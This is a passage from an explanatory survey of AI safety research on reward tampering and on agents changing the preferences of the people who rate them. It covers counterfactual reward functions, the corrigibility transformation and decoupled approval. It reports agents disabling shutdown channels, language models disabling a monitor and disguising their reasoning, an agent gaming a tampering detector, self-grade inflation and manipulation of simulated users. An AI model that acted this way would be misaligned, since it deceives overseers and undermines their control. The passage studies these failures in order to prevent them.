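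Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different procedure, which holds the user's opinions at a default when it computes the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Kenton and colleagues' general rule is to trust an incentive diagram only when no arrows lead into any mechanism except the policy's. Beyond the frozen user model, they list other work that the problem puts in doubt, including the diagrams of Kasirzadeh and Evans, those of Langlois and Everitt, and the analysis of reward tampering behind current-reward-function optimization.

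### Selecting the version that does best

Developers can also undo the benefit of rewarding a recommender on a model of the user's original opinions if they judge the finished recommenders on real clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the effect of adding a second learning process, an outer loop, on top of the first. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a learner changes the data it later receives, as a recommender does when it changes its users. They call an incentive hidden when a behavior would improve performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. The incentive to change users is normally hidden in a one-step learner, because the benefit arrives after the one step that training counts.

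Krueger and colleagues' simplest test with rewards is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the present reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. A learner trained only on the present reward should always defect, and ordinary ones almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learners' settings. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each was still trained only on its present reward.

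One reason is that the outer loop compares learners over a period long enough for the benefits of cooperation to appear. But learners also cooperated when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the outer loop scores it. Q-learning with a horizon of one step and no outer loop made a similar mistake in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially arranged start. An agent trained with a horizon of one step can therefore still learn to give up immediate reward for later reward.

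Krueger and colleagues simulated recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, with more loyal types more likely to appear. A small neural network, trained only to predict which article the user will choose, picks the article for the top position. The user's type then becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in that article, and its interest in that kind of article rises a little. Twenty networks each had their own copy of the simulation, all starting with the same users. In twenty trials, the most accurate networks replaced the least accurate every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues repeated these trials with the same random seeds but without the replacement.

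With replacement, the networks became accurate faster, and users' interests moved faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps the site usually had only one type of user left.

Accuracy and drift rise together in this simulation even under ordinary training, because a network that knows what users like keeps showing it to them, which makes them like it more. Krueger and colleagues therefore also plotted drift against accuracy. Replacement was associated with less drift than ordinary training at low accuracy and with more only above 60% accuracy, which they take as a sign that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as the starting mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. They built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only how much an outer loop can add to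 it.

Their remedy is context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner makes its users more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals. In the cooperation game, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except with a population of ten and an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

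Swapping failed in the recommendation world. Combined with replacement, it had no clear effect on the speed or extent of the drift, and without replacement it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this world because the copies become different, so the best recommendation in one may not be the best in another. Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner returns to the same copy after a full round, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. When they reran the simulation to test path-specific training, swapping reduced drift at first but led to more of it later, once the networks trained with swapping had become more accurate.

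A company can create an outer loop without population-based training. If it tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most real clicks, it favors versions that happen to make users click more by changing their preferences. Training every version on a frozen user model doesn't prevent this, because the company still selects on real clicks. To prevent it, the company would also have to choose the winner by the clicks the frozen model predicts.

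### Retraining on people the system has changed

A frozen model also goes out of date, because people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the recommender and posts appear on subjects that didn't exist when the developers trained the model. If the developers never update it, the recommender keeps choosing posts to suit each person's old opinions, which is a form of lock-in. Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen model, like current-reward-function optimization, as a way of holding the user's state at its starting value, and they suggest doing so only where developers expect that state to change little.

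So developers will want to refit the model from time to time, and by then their data come from people who have been using the recommender. Suppose that in the panda example the first model is free of the recommender's influence. It predicts a 40% click rate for panda posts, so the recommender shows cats, with an occasional panda for variety. Each panda post wins over 40% of the people who see it. Once more than one panda post in six goes to someone already won over, the overall click rate for pandas passes 50%, and a model refitted to those records favors pandas. The recommender then shows pandas to everyone, and the panda click rate is even higher in the next batch of data. No one rewarded the system for changing people, yet the "original opinions" in the new model are partly a result of what the old recommender showed them.

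In Kenton and colleagues' terms, refitting creates the arrow from people's responses to the scoring rule even if the first model avoided it. They analyze actor-critic, a common training method with much the same structure, in which a critic learns to predict the reward and an actor learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly. They show that the two parts together steer the world toward reward. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent is wrong because it leaves out this incentive, since the critic's score depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. A recommender that maximizes predicted clicks acts as an actor, and a user model that its developers keep correcting against real clicks acts as its critic, though on a slower schedule.

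How close the combination comes to deliberate manipulation depends on what training rewards. If each round of training rewards only that round's predicted clicks, the recommender gains nothing later by changing users' opinions now, and the drift is a by-product. If the company compares versions over several rounds, it will tend to keep the ones whose users became easiest to satisfy by the next refit.

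Studies of recommender feedback loops suggest that the size of the drift depends on the algorithm and on the users. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that two recommendation algorithms, LightGCN and MultiVAE, made simulated users much more alike. Two others, NeuMF and Item-KNN, made them less alike when users followed most of the recommendations. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which a user who always clicks ends up with a weighted average of their first opinion and the recommended one, while a user who clicks less and less over time returns to their first opinion. Neither study tests a frozen user model, so their results are relevant only to the data that developers would use to refit one.

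People can also drop out of those data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a system in which users stay only if it serves them and newcomers tend to resemble existing users. One of two groups shrank to 8.9% of users, although it was not underrepresented at the start. A model refitted at that point would mostly describe the people the old recommender suited.

To refit the model without these faults, developers need clicks from people whom the recommender hasn't influenced yet. Developers can collect some from the first post each new user sees, though new users may differ from old ones. No such clicks exist for someone who has used the site for years. Developers can only estimate what that person would think today if the recommender had never influenced them.

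## Counterfactual reward functions

Counterfactual reward functions use that estimate as the training target. The agent acts in the real world, but each real outcome is scored with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy all along. For someone who has used a recommender for years, this could mean scoring today's posts by the opinions they would hold now if the site had only ever listed posts by date. Unlike a frozen user model, this target changes over time. The score would reflect a loss of interest in football that would have happened anyway, but not one that the recommender caused.

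Everitt and colleagues call the harmless policy π-safe. Let Θ̃ₜ be the settings that the reward function would have had at step t under that policy. An agent choosing at step k then maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θ̃ₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θ̃ₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ̃ₘ),

where the states Sₜ are the ones the agent actually brings about.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. If the agent's reward function is whatever someone put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can learn it but not change it. If the reward function is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can choose it by writing the note itself. If the reward function is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can again learn it but not change it. The agent can still put a note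 in the envelope, but doing so doesn't help it learn what someone else would have written.

### The twin network

Everitt and colleagues draw this objective as a twin network, a causal diagram with two copies of most variables. In one copy, the agent chooses the actions, which lead to the actual states and the actual reward function. In the other, the safe policy chooses them, leading to hypothetical states and a hypothetical reward function. The agent's reward depends on the actual state and the hypothetical reward function.

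The agent has reason to do its task because its actions affect the reward through the actual state. It cannot change the hypothetical reward function, since the safe policy makes every choice in the hypothetical copy. An agent that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist therefore gains nothing from his new ratings, because its reward depends on the ratings of a hypothetical Bob whom the system left alone, and he still rates the conspiracy feed at −100.

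One path does pass through the actual reward function. The agent's action affects that function, the agent observes it, and the observation affects the agent's next action. The agent can use this path only to learn about the hypothetical reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent can have no other incentive concerning the actual reward function. Their conclusion relies on the earlier assumptions that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based.

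Designers will often welcome an agent that tries to learn what people want. But the agent might press people for answers, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates the user. The hypothetical reward function is the only deterrent, and it works only if it covers how the agent treats people, the person would have rated an interrogation badly, and the resulting loss exceeds the value of the answers.

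The agent can also plan for corrections that nobody has made yet. On the board with rocks and diamonds, the ignoring agent was corrected only because the user stood on its route. Suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. A counterfactual agent that knows how the user makes corrections can work out that the settings would have come to reward diamonds under that policy, so it collects diamonds from the start.

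### Rigged and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn their reward function while they act on it. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. They then separate three cases:

- A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with.
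- It is unriggable if, from every point in the episode, that average is the same whatever the agent does.
- It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the history matters only as evidence of those facts. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where h is the history and the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

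If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the process by choosing whom to ask. If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds of each career, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on whom the child asks.

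Another example shows how an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Swapping doesn't change the average reward function, which gives equal weight to a white win and a black win. But the agent has a strong incentive to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

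Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small board version of the career choice. The father is one square west of the start, the mother two squares east, the money one square north, and the stethoscope one square south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent counts each career as half right. For the counterfactual agent, the fixed policy is to walk to the mother, so the right career is whichever one she would name.

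| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behavior | Reward it counts | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

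In the first row, the standard agent knows what its mother will say but wastes four moves asking her, because the answer counts only once the agent has heard it. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking them, because half of the money's value counts as long as it hasn't asked.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, an agent that can rig the process still asks her, because it gets 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, and that any riggable process does under some relabeling of its reward functions.

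The true rewards in the table assume that the mother's answer is correct, and the researchers also chose the fixed policy that consults her. If the father had been the better adviser, the counterfactual agent would have followed the mother just as reliably. The construction stops the agent from influencing the answer, but the quality of the answer depends on the policy the designer picked.

### Ignoring a single channel

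An earlier proposal avoids picking an outside policy. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized an idea of Chris Olah's in which the agent's own behavior serves as the reference. Let A be the agent's action, B the channel to ignore, such as the code of its reward function, and C the outcome. The agent's policy d produces an action, which settles B. Any alternative policy d′ then has to do better with B left as it is:

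v(d′) = E[U(C)], where A comes from d, B follows from A, A′ comes from d′, and C follows from A′ and B.

The policy d is optimal if no alternative scores higher than d itself.

Taylor's example is a paperclip maker with a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. The agent has four options:

- Shut down at once. Nobody presses the button, and the real utility is 0.
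- Press the button and then shut down, for a real utility of 5.
- Make ten paperclips. A person then presses the button, and the real utility is 0.
- Destroy the button and make nine paperclips, for a real utility of 9.

With the button pressed, shutting down at once would count for 10. No single option is optimal, because for each one, another is worth more once the button's state is held fixed. The only solution is to toss a coin between shutting down at once and making ten paperclips. The button then has a 50% chance of being down, and each of the two options appears to be worth 5. Pressing the button appears to be worth 2.5 and destroying it 4.5, so the agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but the two options it chooses between are both really worth 0.

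A comment on the post raises another problem. Suppose the agent sees a coin land, and heads means that someone will press the button. The agent should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples if not, and paperclips are worth slightly more. The agent ignores the coin and always makes paperclips, because the coin it saw gives no information about the separate draw that determines B in the formula. An agent built this way would also overlook signs that a person was about to change their mind. A twin network can avoid this problem, since both copies of the world can share the same coin.

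Armstrong's reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, uses a separate, fixed distribution over actions to determine the channel's value, which is close to a counterfactual reward function. One objection in the comments is that if nobody would press the button under the fixed distribution, the agent will be confident that nobody has pressed it and won't check.

The other objection is that the agent can exploit the formula, because it conditions on the button's state, whereas Taylor's version sets that state. The agent can buy a lottery ticket and arrange to press the button if it loses. The part of its score that assumes an unpressed button is then calculated as if it had certainly won the lottery.

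### The price of a counterfactual

A counterfactual reward function never existed, so it has to be estimated. Everitt and colleagues say the agent can learn to do this if the process that produces the reward function is stable and works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. That is plausible for a user who corrects a setting on a board. It is much harder to be confident about how someone's politics would have developed over five years without a particular news feed.

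Research on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, offers a way to check such estimates. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may pick an answer that comes true because people read it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a design in which a random event sometimes erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is scored only on those occasions. The oracle therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the agent's planning model, so no real answers have to be erased, but the prediction is only as good as the model.

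A recommender could do something similar by serving the safe policy to a random group of users. Their opinions would show how people's views develop on average without the trained recommender, though not what any one regular user would have thought. The oracle paper warns that if anyone asks a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first will predict a world that the second has influenced. A similar problem arises if users in the comparison group spend their time on another company's feed.

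The designers also have to choose the safe policy, which need not be a good way to behave. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a band and loses a point for serving anyone without one. It also loses a point each time it asks for ID. People check 1% of customers, correct any wrong band and deduct a point from the robot. Giving a band to an underage customer earns the robot 0.98 points on average, so it gives bands to everybody.

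Armstrong and O'Rourke propose fixing this by scoring each drink according to whether the customer would have had a band if the robot had always asked for ID. Always asking is a poor policy, with an expected score of −1, but under it only adults get bands. The robot then gives bands and drinks to exactly those customers it believes are adults. It still makes mistakes, because judging by appearance is right only two times in three, but giving out bands no longer raises its score. A recommender has no equally obvious reference policy, since showing people nothing, random posts or the newest posts would each lead to different opinions. Path-specific objectives require the same choice of baseline.

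The most serious drawback is that the agent may disregard real changes of mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their remedy does not work when people want the actual event to control the agent. If a manager cut the band off a drunken adult, the robot would keep serving the customer, because an ID check would have given them a band. Armstrong and O'Rourke's variant for such cases counts a drink only when a person has independently checked the customer's ID.

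Suppose a system recommends an article about conditions in clothing factories, and a shopper who reads it stops wanting cheap clothes. The system keeps offering them because she would still want them if she had never seen the article. It treats her complaints only as evidence of what she would want in that case. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should ignore possible changes to the learning process itself, as an ignoring agent ignores possible changes to its reward function. It would then have no reason to stop people from switching it back to the reward function currently in use.

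### Rewarding actions as if updates could be refused

Another method keeps the real updates and uses a counterfactual only to compute the reward. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) converts any long-term goal into a corrigible version, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes sent through designated channels. The first version, Hudson (2025), had experiments only in gridworlds, and the revision adds experiments with language models.

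The agent must really be able to refuse updates at no cost. Each of its choices therefore has two parts, a basic action a and a decision i to refuse (0) or accept (1) any update that arrives while it acts. Its reward for that choice is

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0.

Q(s, a₀) is the agent's prediction of the total discounted reward under the original goal if it takes action a in state s, refuses updates and keeps pursuing that goal. The bonus δ is a small positive number. The agent maximizes this reward over a one-step horizon, but the prediction inside the reward covers the original goal's full horizon.

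Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a tile where a shutdown request may arrive. A button elsewhere disables the requests. The table uses the reward (32), discount (5% per step), chance of a request (90%) and bonus (8) from Hudson's experiment. The route lengths, five steps directly and nine by way of the button, are made up.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
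|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 20.2 | 28.2 |

Refusing doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the original goal already favors refusal over the detour. The transformation then gives accepting the same value as refusing, plus the bonus. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

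Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. The original goal must be "basic", meaning that it places no value on which goal the agent has. The performance result also requires that the same action in the same situation has the same results whatever the agent's goal, apart from some chance that the goal survives an update. This condition would fail if people treated the agent differently once they knew its goal, although Hudson expects them to cooperate more with a corrigible agent.

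In the first gridworld, one tile sent shutdown requests through a designated channel and another sent them through an undesignated one. Where designated requests could arrive, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs, which is nearly every request sent. Four other versions accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. One of these, which could not refuse, learned to disable the designated channel in 63% and 80% of runs. The comparison slightly favors the transformed agent, because Hudson first trained all the agents on examples that refused shutdown, so the ordinary agents only had to keep the behavior they had already learned.

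In the second gridworld, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for the standard agent. The agent that couldn't refuse updates mostly avoided the supervised fruit. An agent given a large reward for each accepted update did nearly as well where fruit was plentiful (96%), but accepted an update in only 74% of tests where it was scarce.

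Hudson tested the language models on 64 coding problems whose tests a program can pass only by cheating. Another model read their reasoning and would block the code if it detected an intention to cheat. When told to pass the tests without getting caught, the models disabled this monitor in 73% of the cases where they could, averaged over three models. With the transformed goal, they did so in 1%. The rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, though nearly all of these attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

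The language-model result is weak evidence for the method. The transformed goal was a sentence telling the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it. Much of the drop may come from the models following that instruction. Hudson leaves training models on the transformed reward for later work.

### When the update is a change of mind

Hudson's examples involve developers correcting an agent. If the agent's goal is instead a model of a user's preferences, the updates come from that user. Suppose the goal is natural Bob's ratings, and a change in his ratings counts as an update. The agent scores the conspiracy feed as if it would refuse that update, and it gets the same bonus whether or not it shows the feed, so it doesn't try to change his ratings.

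If Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist anyway, perhaps because of a post the agent showed him for other reasons, he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy content. The transformed agent accepts the update and shows him more, whereas a counterfactual reward function would keep using the ratings he would have given if left alone. Neither method checks why a person's preferences changed, so the counterfactual reward function would also disregard the new wishes of the shopper persuaded by an accurate article, while the transformed agent would respect them.

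Hudson is aware of this. The companion post *Defining corrigible and useful goals* mentions that people's preferences may change partly because of the AI, and it counts openness to such changes as a strength because this openness avoids locking in present values. In a comment, Max Harms points out that the 2015 paper that introduced corrigibility also required that the agent not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Hudson's list of that paper's requirements omits this one.

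The guarantee also weakens when an agent can exert influence without giving anything up. The transformation discourages an agent from blocking updates only if it has to give up something to do so, and Hudson advises designers to make sure that it always does. On a board, the agent has to use moves to walk to the button. In conversation, an agent may give up nothing by using a reassuring phrase that stops someone from complaining, and if the phrase also raises their ratings, both the original and the transformed goals favor it.

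The method also does not help when the person's preferences are not part of the agent's goal. A recommender that earns a point per click keeps that goal whether or not it refuses updates, and in the panda example it still gains by winning readers over. The transformation adds the same bonus for showing pandas as for showing cats, so the recommender keeps showing pandas.

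## Decoupled approval

Most of the methods so far replace a person's actual ratings with predicted or hypothetical ones, because the agent may have influenced the actual ones. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) keeps the actual ratings but changes which action the agent asks about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks a person to rate the other. It learns only from that rating.

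The paper begins with the example of an automated personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the answers. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by making them more inclined to give high ratings or giving them preferences that follow simple rules.

### Rating one action while taking another

Approval here means a rating that already reflects the consequences the rater expects. If a person approves of an hour's piano practice because of a concert next month, the agent can maximize approval with a horizon of one step, without planning for the concert.

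A one-step horizon doesn't prevent tampering that works immediately. In the Alignment Newsletter, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of an assistant that saves its user's ratings in a file and trains on that file. The rating of an action reaches the learning algorithm only after the assistant takes that action. If the action was to overwrite the file with perfect scores, the algorithm receives a perfect score for overwriting it.

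*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) traced this problem to ordinary agents observing a state's reward only while they are in that state. If a state inflates its own reward, no other observation can contradict it. The paper proposed decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states.

Its example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary agent sees 0 in one state and 1 in the other. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. A decoupled agent sees both rewards from each state. If it sees the same 0 and 1 from both states, those are the true rewards, because at least one state is uncorrupted.

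Some limit on corruption is necessary. If every state could corrupt the rewards in the same way, an agent could not tell from its observations whether the rewards were corrupted.

An agent can decouple approval by describing each action to a person and getting a rating before carrying it out. The action then can't affect its own rating, but the person has to answer before every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical. Their method lets the person answer later, and samples the action to be rated independently of the action taken, which may corrupt the rating. Farquhar and colleagues class this method as a path-specific objective whose baseline is another sample from the agent's own policy.

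### Why tampering cancels out

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and let θ be the policy's adjustable settings. Each training step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a and, independently, a query k, both from π.
2. It takes action a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. It receives a rating d for the query k.
4. It changes its settings by θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s).

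The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change the settings to make k more likely, and α is a small step size. A higher rating pushes the policy harder toward the action the agent asked about. Ordinary approval training is the same, except that k is always the action the agent took.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about tampering. Let δ(s, k) be the person's true approval of k. The recorded rating has to be d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where the distortion c(s′) can depend on where the agent's action led but not on the query. In other words, tampering has to shift the ratings of all queries by the same amount. The average update is then

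E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The distortion separates into its own product because s′ depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total. Only the true approval remains, so the average update is the one the agent would have received without tampering.

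The paper's smallest example has two actions, here called working (true approval 1) and tampering (true approval 0). Tampering adds 10 to the agent's next rating. If the policy currently chooses each action half the time, a rating for tampering pushes it toward tampering by half the rating, and a rating for working pushes it away from tampering by half the rating.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Recorded rating | Push toward tampering |
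|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, the same as with honest ratings. Ordinary approval training includes only the cases where the two actions match. Its average push is +2.25, so the agent learns to tamper.

The cancellation holds only on average. Individual updates of −5.5 and +5 are much larger than the −0.25 that remains, so an agent that often tampers needs many ratings before it learns to stop.

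Q-learning needs an extra correction, even though the agent draws its two actions independently. The algorithm estimates the value of each action and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. While the estimate for tampering is higher, the agent usually tampers and asks about tampering, so that estimate stays near 10. Occasionally it asks about working just after it has tampered, and the estimate for working rises toward 11. Once the estimate for working is higher, the agent starts working, the ratings for working fall to 1, and the agent goes back to tampering.

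Uesato and colleagues fix this by making larger updates for actions the agent rarely asks about. They ran the example from random starting estimates, and the agent using corrected Q-learning preferred working in more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval.

### When the person changes

Persuasion usually violates the assumption, because it makes someone like a particular option more. Suppose the assistant can run errands, which its user rates 1, or promote a shopping service, which she rates 0. For a moment after hearing the promotion, she rates promotion 10 but still rates errands 1.

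| Action taken | Action asked about | Rating | Push toward promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands | Errands | 1 | −0.5 |
| Errands | Promotion | 0 | 0 |
| Promotion | Errands | 1 | −0.5 |
| Promotion | Promotion | 10 | +5 |

The average push is now +1 toward promotion. In the tampering example, a rating of 11 for working offset the 10 for tampering. Here nothing offsets the 10, because the promotion did not also make her like errands more.

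Decoupling still helps if the agent rarely promotes the service. If the agent promotes it with probability p, promotion gets an average rating of 10p, compared with 1 for errands. The update therefore favors promotion only when p is above 10%, whereas ordinary approval favors it at any probability. In the conspiracy example, the threshold is about 35% if Bob's ratings serve as approvals and he starts each step in his natural state.

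Uesato and colleagues call an action that raises its own rating "self-aggrandizing" and say that such actions make their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee would hold if the agent chose these actions rarely enough at each step, but they leave this to future work. The thresholds above fit that suspicion, but they also show that a policy that starts above the threshold becomes more manipulative with training.

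The threshold disappears if the change in the user is permanent. Once she has come to like the promotion, she rates it 10 whichever action the agent takes, and every later update favors it. A single promotion, tried at random during training, would be enough to cause this. Shah makes a similar point about tampering in general. The paper's experiments reset the world after each episode, which undoes any tampering, but in many real settings nothing would. Not reinforcing an action doesn't help if taking it once has already caused the damage.

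### Tampering with a rating and changing the rater

An agent can raise its rating by tampering, so that the recorded number differs from what the person thinks, or by changing what the person sincerely thinks. After tampering, a better method could still recover the person's true rating. But if the person's views have changed, the recorded rating is already accurate, and whether to call it corrupt depends on whether their earlier or later views should count.

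Both occur in language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested two small models on three tasks and found that when a model's grade for its own work determines its reward, inflating the grade always earns more reward than an honest attempt. The inflated grade does not change anyone's opinion. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to encourage users' self-destructive tendencies or to steer them away from actions that would lead to negative feedback, so they earned reward by influencing the users who gave it.

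*REALab* (2020), which introduced the test environment for decoupled approval, lists human supervisors among the things an agent can corrupt. But the formal model in Uesato and colleagues defines true approval as what the person prefers in the current state. If the user's opinions are part of that state, true approval changes when they do. An agent that meets the guarantee would then learn to please the changed user, much as the ignoring agent accepts whatever reward function is in force.

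The guarantee therefore covers only part of the personal-assistant example. If the assistant makes its user raise every rating by the same amount, the increase cancels out and the assistant gains nothing. The guarantee also holds if the user starts to double every rating, because doubling changes the size of the average update but not its direction. But if the assistant simplifies its user's tastes, ratings rise for the options that fit those tastes and fall for the rest, and the proof no longer applies. The one-step horizon still helps, because the assistant gets no reward for preparing a change that would only benefit it later.

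Decoupling also requires that asking for feedback on an action doesn't have the same effect as taking it. This holds for a robot, because a person can rate "push the block" without the robot pushing anything. But a person normally has to read a chatbot's reply to rate it, so the reply can influence its own rating even if the chatbot never sent it as its answer. The distortion then depends on which reply is being rated, so it doesn't cancel out, and decoupling does little against sycophancy.

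### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the feedback passes through objects that the agent can move. Two blocks store each rating as the distance between them. Pushing one block corrupts the next rating, while pushing the other corrupts every later rating in the episode.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent sees the world in first person and collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

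The approvals came from a neural network rather than from people. The network had been trained beforehand on the same task, with a secure reward that bypassed the blocks. It rated each action by how much better that action was than the average one in that situation. It had not been trained to recognize tampering, so its ratings neither rewarded nor punished tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

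| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure reward had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% rate is a baseline for how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, the training method in the four steps above, matched that rate.

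Much of the improvement came from the one-step horizon. Agents trained on ordinary approval never went out of their way to tamper, but if they came across a block while collecting apples, they threw it to raise their score and then carried on. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering.

The results are averages over only two training runs per agent. Tampering rates differed between runs by less than 3 percentage points, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they differed by 20 across three runs. The drop from 18% to 6% is therefore probably real, while the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 points is too small to be meaningful.

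The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labeled examples. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability exceeded one half. On a standard agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. An agent that trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognizing tampering, so an agent can't exploit it this way as long as its assumption holds. Shah notes that when the assistant proposes rewriting the file of ratings, the overseer only has to see that this doesn't help the user, not that it would corrupt the training.

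Two further tests show when decoupling matters. In a task called Seek-Avoid, the approver had learned to avoid tampering, and every agent trained on approval tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. In 1,000 small, randomly generated environments where the distortions were larger than the rewards, the decoupled agent reached at least 80% of its approver's score in every environment, while an agent trained on ordinary approval did so in 35% of them.

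None of these experiments tests what happens when an agent changes the rater. The approver was a fixed network whose judgements the agent could not alter. The measure of tampering would also miss such a change, because it compares the recorded rating with the one the approver gave, and these would still match if an assistant had changed its user's preferences.

### Foresight has to come from the approver

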